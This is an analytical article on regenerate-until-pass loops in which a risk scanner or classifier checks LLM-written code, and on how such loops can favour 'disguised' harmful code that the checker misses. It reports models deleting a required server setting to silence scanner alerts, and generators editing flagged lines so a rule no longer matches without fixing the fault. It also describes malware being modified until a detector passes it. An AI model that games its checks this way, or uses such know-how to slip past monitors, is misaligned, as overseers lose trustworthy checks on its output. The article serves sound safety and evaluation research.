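# Regenerating code until a risk classifier passes it, and whether this selects for disguised code

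## What the loop does and what can come out of it

Lunghi, Djire and colleagues note in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) that language models, AI systems that generate text or code from written requests, write a growing share of software, and that much of it goes into use with less human review than before. One common safeguard is a regenerate-until-pass loop, in which a second program checks each version of the code for risks. The loop discards or revises each version that fails and delivers the first one that passes.

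Code can get a low risk score because it is safe or because the checker does not recognise what is wrong with it. The operator cannot tell which from the score alone, and every new attempt is another chance for code of the second kind to turn up.

### One request, step by step

Take a developer who asks for a function that accepts a file from a visitor to a website and stores it in an uploads folder. The model that writes the code is the generator, and each version it writes is a draft. A first draft in Python might come down to this:

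```python
def upload(file):
    path = os.path.join(UPLOAD_DIR, file.filename)
    file.save(path)
```

The function works, but it doesn't check the filename the visitor supplies. A name containing `../`, which most operating systems read as "go up one folder", can save the file elsewhere on the server and, for instance, overwrite a configuration file. This weakness is called path traversal. MITRE's *CWE-22*, its entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, includes an example of an upload function with the same fault.

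Code generators do produce path-traversal vulnerabilities. *Eradicating the Unseen* (2025) traced one vulnerable pattern that emerged around 2010 and found 1,756 exploitable copies of it in GitHub projects. It also showed that chatbots reproduced the pattern even when asked for secure code. In *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026), 79% of the path-traversal cases came from code that did too little to clean up outside input. Some drafts had no check, and others checked little more than the file extension.

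The draft goes to the risk scorer, which is the classifier, scanner or model that rates how risky a draft is. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and the operator has set the threshold at 0.3, so a draft passes if it scores below 0.3. The draft above scores 0.8, so it fails and the loop runs the generator again. The second draft checks where the file would end up and rejects any name that leads outside the folder. It scores 0.1, so it passes and goes to the developer. Many scanners give a list of alerts instead of a number, in which case a draft passes when the list is empty.

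Real loops also limit the number of attempts, and they differ in what they do at the limit. The procedure in *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2026) reverts to the previous version of the code. One of the loops that Lunghi and colleagues compared returns the candidate with the fewest alerts, so a developer can receive code that never passed. An auditor should find out early which of these a loop does, because a log that records only "delivered" doesn't show which one happened.

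### Misses and false alarms

Harmful code here means code that does damage or lets somebody else do it, including both malware and honest mistakes like the one above. A miss is a harmful draft that passes, and a false alarm is a safe draft that the scorer rejects.

*Finding Vulnerabilities via LLM-Augmented Semantics-Aware Type-Checking* (Wang, Xu and Asokan, 2026) describes a real false alarm and a real miss, both involving path traversal. In the false alarm, maintainers had fixed an upload function by adding a filename check, but CodeQL, a widely used scanner, did not recognise the check as protection. The miss involved a popular library function that opens whatever file path it receives. A person can tell this from the function's declaration, but neither CodeQL nor Bandit, another scanner, recognised that it reads files, so a path chosen by a visitor could reach it without an alert.

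Three rates describe how a scorer behaves over many drafts:

- The miss rate is the share of harmful drafts that the scorer passes.
- The false alarm rate is the share of safe drafts that it rejects.
- The pass rate is the share of all drafts, safe and harmful, that it passes.

Figures from Lunghi and colleagues show how far apart these rates can be. On a set of Python tasks called RiskyPy, the model DeepSeek-V4.1-flash produced 211 working programs, of which a language model judged 96 insecure and 115 secure. The scanners, Semgrep and Bandit, flagged 90 of the insecure programs (a miss rate of 6%) and 99 of the secure ones (a false alarm rate of 86%), for an overall pass rate of 10%. The exact percentages deserve little weight because the language model's verdicts are uncertain; two human experts who labelled the same 50 programs agreed on only 33. But the gap between 6% and 86% is too wide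 for this uncertainty to explain.

RiskyPy also makes the scanners look better than they are, because it includes only tasks on which scanners had raised alerts. On SecEvalPlus, a set of tasks whose weaknesses often leave no recognizable pattern in the text, the same two scanners flagged only 4.2% to 5.6% of the working but insecure programs, a miss rate above 94%. The miss rate therefore depends on the kind of code as well as the scorer, and a vendor's single figure may be a poor guide to the miss rate in a given loop. The miss rate also isn't the share of passing drafts that are harmful. In the RiskyPy example, the miss rate was only 6%, but 6 of the 22 programs that passed were insecure, which is more than a quarter.

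"False positive" has opposite meanings in research on verifiers and in security. Verifiers are programs that accept or reject a model's answers, and in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) use "false positive" for a wrong answer that the verifier accepts. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, uses it for harmless content that a security tool classifies as malicious (*False Positive*), and calls a threat that the tool fails to detect a "false negative" (*False Negative*). A false positive rate of 5% therefore means that bad code gets through in verifier research, but that good code gets blocked in security. Calling the first error a "miss" and the second a "false alarm" avoids the confusion.

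### What a passing draft can be

The loop can produce four kinds of draft that pass the classifier. The intended kind is safe code, which does what the developer asked and harms nobody.

Plain harmful code is harmful code of a kind the scorer usually catches, but it can pass by chance. For example, if the scorer catches an unchecked filename nine times in ten, it misses one the tenth time. When the scorer is a language model, chance can affect the score itself, since the same draft may get a different score on a second run. A scanner with fixed rules always gives the same result for the same text, so whether the code passes depends on chance differences in how the draft was generated.

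Disguised code is working harmful code that the scorer usually misses because what the scorer reads looks harmless. Code can be disguised without anyone trying to hide anything. If a generator sends the visitor's path through the library function from the example above only because that function is convenient, its code is still disguised from CodeQL and Bandit. The same draft may be plain to another scorer. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies, cites a comparison in which Bandit flagged 28% to 46% of a set of generated programs, while CodeQL flagged 9.1% to 17% of the same programs. So to tell whether a single harmful draft that got through is plain or disguised, one has to know how often the scorer catches code of that kind.

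Non-working code passes because it has lost the risky part along with the required function. For example, an upload function that never saves the file has no path traversal vulnerability. As Kadam puts it, a program that does nothing is "trivially secure". Lunghi and colleagues observed this in practice. They gave models tasks in which a web server had to accept connections from outside its own machine, but a scanner rule flagged the setting that allows this. The models removed the setting in 79 of 83 cases, despite instructions to put the task first. This made the servers unreachable, so test attacks on them failed too, and counting only successful attacks would have shown an improvement.

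The same study sorts what follows an alert into categories close to these. "Solved" means the program is secure and works, "Broke" means it no longer works, and "Silenced" means the alert is gone and the program works but is still insecure. Some silenced programs may be disguised code. The label also applies when the model fixed the fault behind the alert but an unrelated weakness remains, so the number of silenced alerts is an upper limit on the alerts that went away while their fault stayed.

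The generator's first drafts are a mix of safe, plain harmful, disguised and non-working code, and the loop delivers these in different proportions. Someone who runs a loop needs to know how the proportions change, and above all whether the loop raises the share of safe code or the share of disguised code.

### Stopping and trying again

A filter that stops on rejection delivers no code when a draft fails. The developer sees an error, or the request goes to a person. A loop generates another draft instead, which changes what reaches the user even if the scorer is the same.

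Suppose, for illustration, that each draft has a 70% chance of being rejected, a 28% chance of being safe and passing, and a 2% chance of being harmful and passing. Out of 100 requests, a filter that stops after one draft delivers 28 safe programs and 2 harmful ones, and leaves 70 requests unanswered. A loop that retries until something passes answers all 100, with about 93 safe programs and 7 harmful ones. One in fifteen delivered programs is harmful in both cases, but the loop delivers more than three times as many harmful programs because it also answers the 70 requests that the filter leaves unanswered.

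That arithmetic assumes a blind retry, which is a fresh draft from the same generator with no information about the rejection. Blind retries only draw again from the kinds of code the generator was already likely to write. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, built a loop of this sort for text. A model continued short stories, a classifier checked for injuries to the characters, and the system sampled until the classifier accepted a sentence. When the threshold was strict enough to reject about a third of the proposals, the share of sentences with an injury fell from about 2.4% to 0.003%. This is about as good as published results for a retry loop get, and it holds for sentences that the model produced in the ordinary way. People who tried to write injuries that the same classifier would accept succeeded easily until the researchers retrained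 it on such attempts.

In a guided retry, the generator writes a new draft knowing that the previous one was rejected, what it scored, or why it was rejected. Most code scanners make this easy because their alerts name a rule and a line. The generator may use this information to fix the fault, or it may change the line so that the rule no longer applies without fixing the fault. The loop counts either as a success. Guided retries can also change the proportions of different kinds of drafts from one attempt to the next, so the constant one in fifteen no longer holds.

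### Reading code and running it

Scorers can use static or dynamic analysis. Static analysis examines source code without executing it, as NIST's *static code analyzer* does. Dynamic analysis runs the program and monitors its behaviour, as NIST's *dynamic code analyzer* does. For the upload function, a static scanner traces the filename through the code from the visitor's request to the line that saves the file. A dynamic test calls the function with a filename that points outside the folder and checks where the file is saved. Even a very capable language model is doing static analysis in this sense when it rates a draft by reading it.

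MITRE rates automated static and dynamic tools in general as highly effective against path traversal, but the false alarm and the miss that Wang and colleagues describe both involve path traversal. Static analysis is fast, needs few resources and can cover code that no test would reach, but it has to infer behaviour from text, so harmful code can look harmless to it. A dynamic test observes real behaviour only for the inputs somebody thought to try, so it can miss harm that other inputs would trigger.

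This makes it useful to have a held-out check, which is a safety test that plays no part in deciding which drafts pass. Lunghi and colleagues used security tests, live attacks and the language-model judge as held-out checks, because scoring the finished programs with the scanners that had guided the models would have been circular.

### Where such loops run, and what malware research has to do with them

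The loop is most common in ordinary software testing, where researchers resample a model's solutions until one passes a set of unit tests, small programs that compare a function's output with the right answer. It is also used with security scanners. Kadam counts 124 studies of loops that return a tool's output to the model until the tool reports no more problems or the budget runs out, though the tools include compilers and speed measurements as well as scanners. Commercial products combine tests and scanners. GitHub reports that its coding agent runs a project's tests and several security tools, and tries to resolve any problems before it requests review (*Configure Copilot coding agent's validation tools*, 2026). The company has extended the security scans, which are on by default, to agents from other companies (*Security validation for third-party coding agents*, 2026). Its repair feature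 proposes a fix for an alert, reruns the original analysis, and iterates if needed (*Agentic autofix for code scanning alerts in public preview*, 2026). Because the scanner that raised the alert also confirms the repair, a held-out check has to come from the person who reviews the result. The loop is also used with filters on generated text, like the story filter above, and some schemes for supervising AI agents apply the same pattern to an agent's proposed actions.

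Malware researchers have long run a similar loop. They take a program that is already harmful, change it, show it to a detector, and repeat. *Phantomware* (2026), a paper on training better detectors, describes repeatedly modifying a program while keeping its function, until the detector puts the probability of malice below 0.5. Each step is a functionality-preserving transformation, which changes a program's form but not its behaviour. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) uses the term for changes that keep the malicious function and get past a classifier. No algorithm can decide in general whether two programs behave alike, so Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, treat the old and new versions as equivalent if they agree on a suite of tests. Because the harmful behaviour is fixed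 in this way, a program that gets past the detector cannot be safe code or non-working code. A coding loop has no such constraint, so its generator can also get past the scorer by repairing the fault. Malware experiments can therefore show how readily disguise arises when it is the only way to pass, but not how often a generator produces disguised code when it could pass in other ways.

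## Working out what a pass is worth

A loop delivers the first draft that passes, whether safe or disguised, so the amount of disguised code it delivers depends on what else the generator writes. For blind retries on a single task, ordinary probability gives the exact proportions.

### One task, many drafts

When retries are blind, every draft comes from the same generator and the same request, and rejected drafts don't affect later ones. The draft that passes is therefore an ordinary draft that the operator also knows has passed. In probability terms, the loop conditions on a pass, and the number of earlier rejections makes no difference. Similarly, if you roll a die until it shows an even number, the final roll is a 2 one time in three, whether it comes first or twentieth.

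Each kind of code ends up with this share of what the loop delivers:

share after the loop = share before × chance of passing ÷ overall pass rate

For harmful code the chance of passing is the miss rate. For safe code it is 100% minus the false alarm rate.

The number of tries doesn't appear in the formula because the failed drafts cancel out. Suppose a kind of code makes up a share *s* of all drafts and passes with probability *m*, and the overall pass rate is *P*. The loop delivers this kind on the fourth try if three drafts fail and the next one is of this kind and passes, which has probability (1 − *P*)³ × *s* × *m*. The chance that the loop delivers any code on the fourth try is (1 − *P*)³ × *P*. Dividing the first probability by the second gives this kind's share of the code delivered on that try, *s* × *m* ÷ *P*, and the result is the same for every other try. Rao, Yu and colleagues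 (2026) derive the formula for mathematics answers in *Mining or Synthesis?* and call the result "formally independent of N", where N is the number of attempts.

More tries make it more likely that a draft passes. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the average number of tries needed as 1 ÷ *P*, where *P* is the pass rate, so a pass rate of 20% means an average of five drafts. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives the chance of ending up with a correct answer as the chance that at least one of N drafts passes, 1 − (1 − *P*)^N, multiplied by the share of passing drafts that are correct. Only the first factor grows with N, so the chance of a correct answer cannot exceed the second, and more tries add almost nothing once the first is close to 1.

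The formula holds only if the drafts are independent. Near-copies of one draft break this condition, and Iyengar lists such duplicates among the things the calculation leaves out. Retries that use feedback also break it. *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (2026) warns that a check that is reliable on isolated drafts can let through more and more bad ones once the generator adapts to the check's verdicts.

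### When disguised code gains share

A kind of code gains share when it is more likely to pass than the average draft. Disguised code therefore gains share only if its miss rate, the chance that the scorer passes it, exceeds the overall pass rate. This is hard when most drafts are safe and pass, but easy when the scorer rejects nearly everything.

Each safe draft that the scorer rejects lowers the pass rate, and so lowers the miss rate that disguised code needs in order to gain share. In the RiskyPy test by Lunghi and colleagues, such false alarms helped push the pass rate down to about 10%. In a loop with those scanners, any kind of insecure code with a miss rate above 10% would therefore make up a larger share of the accepted code than of the drafts.

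Three worked cases, all with illustrative numbers, show how much the generator's mix of drafts matters. In each, the scorer rejects 5% of safe drafts and misses 5% of plain harmful drafts and 80% of disguised ones.

In case A, 90% of the drafts are safe, 9% are plain harmful code and 1% are disguised harmful code. The drafts that pass make up 85.5% + 0.45% + 0.8% = 86.75% of all drafts. Harmful code accounts for 1.25 points of that, so 1.4% of the code the loop delivers is harmful, down from 10% of the drafts. The share of disguised code also falls, from 1% to 0.9%, because its miss rate of 80% is slightly below the overall pass rate.

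In case B, 10% of the drafts are safe, 81% are plain and 9% are disguised. The pass rate drops to 20.75%. The loop still helps overall, since the harmful share falls from 90% of drafts to 54% of the code that passes, but the disguised share rises from 9% to 35%.

In case C every draft is harmful, with 90% plain and 10% disguised. The scorer rejects seven drafts out of eight, but a log showing that rate wouldn't prove that the scorer works, because some draft still passes within 5 tries in 49% of runs and within 10 tries in 74%. Of the harmful code that the loop delivers, 64% is disguised.

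| Illustrative figures | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts: safe / plain / disguised | 90% / 9% / 1% | 10% / 81% / 9% | 0% / 90% / 10% |
| Pass rate | 86.75% | 20.75% | 12.5% |
| Harmful share of delivered code | 1.4% | 54% | 100% |
| Disguised share of delivered code | 0.9% | 35% | 64% |
| Average number of drafts per delivery | 1.2 | 4.8 | 8 |

Case C can arise in at least two ordinary ways. A generator may produce only one pattern for a task, and that pattern may be vulnerable, as with the chatbots in section 1 that reproduced an old path-traversal fault even when the user asked for secure code. Or the generator may write safe drafts that the scorer always rejects, which has the same effect on the loop as writing no safe drafts. In the web-server tasks from section 1, for example, a scanner rule flags a setting that the task needs, so every straightforward solution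 fails. Any code that eventually passes either doesn't work or is written in a way that the rule does not match.

A vendor's data sheet would list the same error rates for the scorer in all three cases. Plain harmful drafts outnumber disguised ones nine to one in each case, so the overall miss rate for harmful code is 12.5%, and the false alarm rate is 5%. *Odds Law* (2026) describes a pass as multiplying the odds that a draft is safe by a fixed number, the chance that a safe draft passes divided by the chance that a harmful one does. Here that number is 95 ÷ 12.5 = 7.6. In case A, a pass turns odds of 9 to 1 in favour of safe code into about 68 to 1. In case B, it turns odds of 1 to 9 into roughly 0.84 to 1, slightly worse than even. In case C, no draft is safe, so the odds stay at zero.

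The calculation also shows that, among harmful programs, the loop always selects for disguise, because disguised code by definition passes more often than plain code. In all three cases, disguised code is 10% of the harmful drafts and 64% of the harmful programs delivered. Somebody who investigated only the harmful programs that reached users would therefore find the same share of disguised code in case A, where the loop makes the output much safer, as in case C. Whether disguised code also becomes more common relative to safe code depends on the generator's mix.

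### Harm per task

Section 1 showed that a loop delivers more harmful programs than a filter that stops at the first rejection, and the three cases show how large the difference can get. If the system stops at the first rejection, the chance that a task ends in harmful code is 1.25% in case A, 11.25% in case B and 12.5% in case C. If it retries until something passes, the chances are 1.4%, 54% and 100%.

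Retrying always multiplies both harmful and safe deliveries by 1 ÷ *P*, the average number of drafts. It therefore adds little harm on a task where most drafts pass, but multiplies the harm by eight on a task where one in eight passes. Out of 100 tasks like case B, stopping at the first rejection yields about 10 safe programs and 11 harmful ones, while retrying yields 46 and 54. The ratio of safe to harmful programs is the same, so an operator who would refuse the first result has no reason to accept the second.

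### When tasks differ

So far we have assumed that the operator knows which kind of task the loop is working on. In practice tasks arrive mixed, and then the number of tries does carry information.

Suppose, again for illustration, that 99% of tasks are like case A, with mostly safe drafts, and 1% are like case C, with no safe drafts. A draft that passes on the first try is then harmful about 1.6% of the time, compared with about 31% for a draft that passes after three rejections.

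Counting tasks shows why. Out of 10,000 tasks, 9,900 are type A and 100 are type C. The scorer rejects 13.25% of drafts for type A tasks and 87.5% for type C tasks, so about 23 type A tasks and 67 type C tasks reach a fourth draft. Three rejections have therefore raised the chance that a task is type C from 1% to 67 in 90, or about 74%. The fourth draft passes on about 20 of the type A tasks, nearly always with safe code, and on about 8 of the type C tasks, always with harmful code.

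| Draft that passes (illustrative) | Chance, before that draft, that the task is type C | Chance that the passing draft is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1% | 1.6% |
| Second | 6% | 2.4% |
| Third | 31% | 7% |
| Fourth | 74% | 31% |
| Fifth | 95% | 74% |

This is consistent with the formula for a single task, where the fourth draft is no worse than the first. The set of tasks still running changes, because easy tasks leave the loop early and tasks for which the generator cannot produce safe code stay in it.

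Late passes are also rare, which limits how much an operator gains by checking only those. If the loop retries without limit, about 243 of the 10,000 tasks end with a harmful program passing the classifier, and 136 of those programs pass as first drafts.

Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026), in *More Bang for the Buck*, use the same inference to save money. Repeated failures suggest that a problem is hard, so the next attempt has a better chance on a different one. They prove that giving each problem one attempt per round, and removing it once it passes, solves more problems for a given budget than staying with each problem until it passes. The result also holds for imperfect checks, provided that the false alarm rate and the miss rate add up to less than 100%, meaning that good answers pass more often than bad ones. This condition is weak, but code scanners can come close to failing it. The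 two rates for RiskyPy, 86% and 6%, add up to 92%. The method also only postpones the hard problems. With enough budget it returns to them, and late passes on them are as suspect as before.

### What resampling experiments found

Stroebl and colleagues measured both effects on code in 2024, using models that are now well out of date. They used HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python tasks, and counted a solution as passing if it satisfied the unit tests supplied with its task. For the held-out check, they used extended versions of the two collections, which contain many more tests. In a typical miss, a function meant to return the positive numbers in a list also converted decimals to whole numbers, which the original tests didn't catch because they contained no decimals.

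For several weaker models, a passing solution was less likely to be correct than a first attempt by GPT-4o, the strongest model in the comparison. No number of retries could close this gap, because retrying does not change the share of passing solutions that are correct.

The researchers then gave each correct program delivered a value of 1, set a penalty for each wrong one, and did not count computing time. The best limit on the number of attempts was often below 10. When the penalty was four times the value of a correct program, the best limit was 5 or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models they plotted. With a high enough penalty, it was zero for some models, so the best policy was not to use those models at all.

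A best limit of five makes sense only because tasks differ. If all tasks were alike, every attempt would have the same expected value, so the operator should either never start or, if computing time were free, never stop. Stroebl and colleagues found that most tasks were either easy or hard for a given model, that the easy ones passed within a few attempts, and that wrong answers made up a growing share of later passes.

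Their appendix contains a small model that has the same structure as the mixed-task calculation above but uses measured values. For Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, 58% of tasks were easy, with 87% of attempts correct, and 42% were hard, with 13% correct. The tests passed every correct solution and a quarter of the wrong ones. With these values, about 16% of solutions that pass on the first draft are wrong, compared with about 62% of those that pass after three rejections. However, the share of wrong passes rose much more slowly for the Code Llama and Command models, and the researchers could not explain why.

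Stroebl and colleagues found that a pass from a weaker model is more likely to be wrong. Iyengar, working from the same data, reports that the miss rate is higher for stronger models. The HumanEval tests passed 1.5% of the wrong solutions from Vicuna-7B, an early small model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. Both findings are true because the stronger model produces far fewer wrong solutions. At these miss rates, if the weak model gets 10% of its attempts right and the strong one 90%, about 12% of the weak model's passes are wrong, against 3% of the strong model's.

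In a code loop, a miss rate measured with last year's generator may therefore be far too low for this year's. If the check produces a score, the threshold can cause part of the problem. Iyengar compared wrong mathematics answers from a larger and a smaller Llama model on 19 reward models, which are trained to score answers. At a fixed threshold, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often on 16 of the 19. The difference disappeared once the threshold was adjusted to let 90% of each generator's correct answers pass. This adjustment isn't possible with pass-or-fail tests, which have no threshold.

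The most direct evidence that late passes are worth less comes from mathematics. Rao and colleagues had the model Qwen3-8B write up to eight answers to each problem, and a program passed an answer if its final result matched the reference. They grouped the problems by how many answers it took to get both a pass and a failure, drew 100 passing answers from each group, and had three mathematicians with doctorates recheck them without knowing which group each answer came from. Two language models rechecked 1,000 passing answers per group.

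| Answers needed | Wrong according to mathematicians | According to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | According to Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28% | 11.8% | 6.7% |
| 3–4 | 35% | 18.4% | 9.5% |
| 5–8 | 49% | 24.4% | 12.6% |

With 100 answers per group, the rise from 28% to 35% could be chance, but the rise from 28% to 49% is too large for that. The rise is gentler than in the illustrative mix of A and C tasks, as expected when the model has some chance of solving all but a few problems.

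The error rates should be read more cautiously than the trend. The groups exclude problems on which the first two answers both passed, so the 28% error rate applies to problems the model already had some trouble with, not to ordinary first passes. The model judges were also told to fail a correct result if the reasoning behind it was unsound. If the mathematicians applied the same standard, some of the answers they marked "wrong" had the right final number. Only one person rated each answer, so there is no measure of how often experts would have agreed.

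Still, such answers are a fair analogy to disguised code, since the matching program checked only the final result and an answer with a broken derivation could pass. Both model judges detected the trend, but they reported only a quarter to a half of the errors that the mathematicians did. An auditor who rechecks passing drafts with another language model may therefore get the direction of a trend right but its size badly wrong.

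Rao and colleagues had predicted the rise. Their simplest argument is that a first pass on attempt N suggests a pass rate of about 1 in N for that problem. If the check misses 10% of wrong answers and passes every right one, this estimate gives an 11% chance that an answer that first passes on the second attempt is wrong. On the fifth attempt the chance is 44%. On the tenth, the estimated pass rate is 10%, which is what misses alone would produce, so the estimate implies that every answer is wrong and the chance reaches 100%. A point estimate like this exaggerates, but they also prove, with a fuller treatment of the uncertainty, that the risk rises with every additional attempt before the first pass.

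### Combining several weak scorers

A better scorer can raise the ceiling, though retries cannot, and the usual proposal is to build one by combining several weak scorers. Zhao and colleagues calculate that when a draft must pass several checks whose errors are independent, each check divides the odds that the delivered draft is wrong by the same factor. The loop also needs more tries, because good drafts have more chances to fail.

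In Case B, where 10% of the drafts are safe, the benefit of adding scorers depends heavily on that independence. With one scorer, 54% of the delivered code is harmful and 35% is disguised. With five scorers of the same quality and fully independent errors, both figures fall to about 28%, because almost no plain harmful code is left. Now suppose that any disguised draft that passes one of the five passes them all, while their false alarms remain independent. The harmful share then falls only to 48%, and practically all of it is disguised. The four extra scorers raise the disguised share from 35% to 48% because they remove safe drafts and plain harmful ones but leave the disguised ones in place. These figures are illustrative too.

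Real scorers lie between these extremes. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, models the range by letting some errors be easier to catch than others. The errors that survive the first few checks are the ones such checks tend to miss, so each further check catches a smaller share of those that remain. In one example, half the answers are wrong initially and each check misses 30% of errors on average, with a moderate correlation of 0.3 between checks. After five checks, assuming independence gives an error rate of 0.24% among the surviving answers, while the model gives 4.7%. After ten, assuming independence understates the error rate by a factor of about 3,000. If some errors get past every check of a given type, there is again a ceiling on what adding checks of that type can achieve. If good answers that always pass are also scarcer than bad answers that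 always pass, adding checks eventually makes the output worse.

This is theory tested on simulated data, but measurements of language-model judges suggest that the correlations are large. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) gives a formula, credited to Kohli, for the number of independent votes a panel is worth: *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*), where *k* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable verifiers, reports that nine leading models used as judges were worth about two votes, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44 under this formula.

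Iyengar shows that majority voting can fail when judges make the same mistakes, because more votes amplify whichever verdict most judges already give. On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of eight judges. Going from one judge call to a majority of nine raised the acceptance of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, but it also raised the acceptance of wrong ones from 50.7% to 53.4%, so the extra calls gave no overall benefit. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same change cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and improved the final results by up to 4.8 percentage points.

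Weighting the scorers can work better than counting them equally. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) describes Weaver, a system that combines up to 33 judges and reward models. It estimates the accuracy of each from the pattern of agreement among them and a small number of labelled examples. With Llama 3.3 70B as the generator, Weaver averaged 87.7% correct on reasoning and mathematics tasks, about the level of o3-mini, a reasoning model. But its estimates assume that the verifiers' errors are independent once one knows whether an answer is correct, and shared blind spots violate that assumption. The gain also does not appear on every benchmark. When Iyengar picked answers by Weaver's combined score, 86% to 93% were right on MATH-500, against about 81% with ordinary judges, but only about 43% were right on GPQA, worse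 than with a single judge call.

Weaver generates many answers and picks the one with the best score, whereas a regenerate-until-pass loop delivers the first answer that clears a threshold. Iyengar proves that, as the number of candidates grows, the result of picking the best depends only on how reliable the scorer is at the very top of its range. For code, the equivalent would be writing many drafts and delivering the one with the lowest risk score. If the drafts with the very lowest scores are mostly safe, this is better than delivering the first draft that passes. If disguised code scores lower than safe code, because safe code has to open files and accept connections to work, each additional draft makes delivering disguised code more likely.

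## Judging how hard the loop pushes against the scorer

The calculations in section 2 assume that a rejection leaves the generator unchanged. But many loops give the generator some information about the rejection, and some use the accepted drafts as training data. The more the scorer influences what the generator writes, the less reliably the original mix of drafts predicts the code that comes out.

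### Five ways to use a risk score

The table orders loops by that influence, from none at the top to the most at the bottom.

| Design | What the loop selects | What to look up in the design |
|---|---|---|
| Blind retry | Any draft below the threshold | Pass rate for each kind of task; whether every retry starts from a clean prompt |
| Lowest-risk of *n* drafts | The draft with the most extreme score | The value of *n*; the rule for ties; whether the winner must also clear a threshold |
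| Retry after a bare rejection | Passing drafts that depart from the rejected one | The exact message the generator receives |
| Revision with a score or reasons | Edits that lower the score | What the feedback contains; how many rounds the loop allows |
| Training on scores or on passing drafts | Habits that score well across many tasks | Whether scores or accepted drafts enter any training set; what else training rewards |

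In the first two designs, the generator writes every draft without feedback. Choosing the lowest-risk of *n* drafts, usually called best-of-*n*, still differs from a blind retry because small differences between scores decide which draft is kept. Design documents often fail to distinguish the two. In statistics, "rejection sampling" normally means keeping only the draws that pass a test, but *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that many papers use the term for best-of-*n*, as *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) does.

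A loop that seems blind may still give the generator feedback. If each retry continues the same conversation, the generator has its rejected draft in context and may steer away from it. The quickest way to check is to read the full text the generator receives on its second attempt.

Some loops can deliver code that never passed the classifier (see section 1). *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) describes a form of rejection sampling that returns the first response if it accepts none. On a task like case C, where every draft is harmful and one in eight passes, such a loop with a limit of five drafts would deliver a rejected draft 51% of the time.

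Training differs from the other designs because its effect outlasts the request. Suppose a team trains the generator on the drafts that passed, and the training reproduces their mix exactly. For tasks like case C, disguised code makes up 10% of drafts before training, 64% after one round and 97% after two. The pass rate climbs from 12.5% to 53% and then 77%, which would look like steady progress on a dashboard, although every program is still harmful. Real training is less exact. Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024) prove in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* that, under a standard assumption of computer science, a language model cannot always match the filtered mix.

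### Measuring the push from blind retries

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the usual measure of how far selection has moved a generator's output. For each program the loop delivers, the probability that the loop delivers it is divided by the probability that the generator writes it in a single draft. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio over the delivered programs.

In a blind loop with pass rate *P*, the ratio is 1 ÷ *P* for every draft that passes, so the divergence is log(1 ÷ *P*). Kim and colleagues also show that any other way of delivering only passing drafts diverges at least as much from the original generator.

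With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Zero nats means no change, one nat means a ratio of about 2.72, and two nats means 2.72 squared, or about 7.4. Blind retries exert 0.14 nats of pressure in case A, 1.57 in case B and 2.08 in case C.

The ratio also limits how much more common any kind of code can be in the output than in the drafts. With a pass rate of one in eight, the limit is eight times. If a generator writes some kind of disguised code once in a million drafts, that code will make up at most eight in a million outputs. Blind retries can therefore produce a lot of disguised code only if the generator already writes a fair amount of it.

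The number of nats doesn't measure harm. Case C has only 2.08 nats of pressure, yet all its output is harmful. The formula also assumes that the scorer always gives the same draft the same verdict. If the scorer is noisy, log(1 ÷ *P*) is an upper limit on the pressure. For example, a scorer that flipped a coin would have a pass rate of 50%, which the formula converts to 0.69 nats, but it wouldn't change the mix of code.

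For best-of-*n*, Gao and colleagues use the corresponding expression log *n* − (*n* − 1) ÷ *n*. It gives 1.2 nats for 8 drafts, 3.6 for 100 and 5.9 for 1,000, so each tenfold increase in drafts adds only about 2.3 nats. The expression assumes that no two drafts tie, so it overstates the pressure when many drafts have the same score, as happens when a scanner raises no alerts on most of them.

Neither expression covers guided retries, because both assume that every draft comes from the original generator. Feedback changes the generator's output before selection, and the pass rate does not measure that change. Kim and colleagues separate the two effects. They trained or prompted a generator to pass more often, then sampled from it until something passed. The logarithm of the pass rate then measures only the distance from the altered generator.

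For example, if 95% of revised drafts pass, the formula gives 0.05 nats, no matter how different those drafts are from what the generator would have written without feedback. The formula would therefore show almost no pressure on the web-server tasks from section 1, where models nearly always removed a setting that the task needed.

Even a correct KL figure is a poor basis for comparing designs. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning, which trains a model by making high-scoring outputs more likely, produced a much larger KL than best-of-*n* for the same improvement. They also warn that a small, well-aimed change can alter a model's behaviour substantially while adding few nats of KL.

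### When a better score stops meaning better code

A risk score is a measurable proxy for safety. Over-optimisation happens when selection or training keeps improving the proxy after the real goal has stopped improving or begun to decline. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the saying that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

Gao and colleagues made the classic measurement of how optimizing against an imperfect scorer affects the quality of answers, using models of the GPT-3 generation. Human judgements were too expensive to collect at the scale they needed, so they used the scores of a 6-billion-parameter "gold" model instead. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate the gold model's preferences. Then they selected or trained answers for high proxy scores and checked the gold scores. As they optimized harder, the gold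 score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

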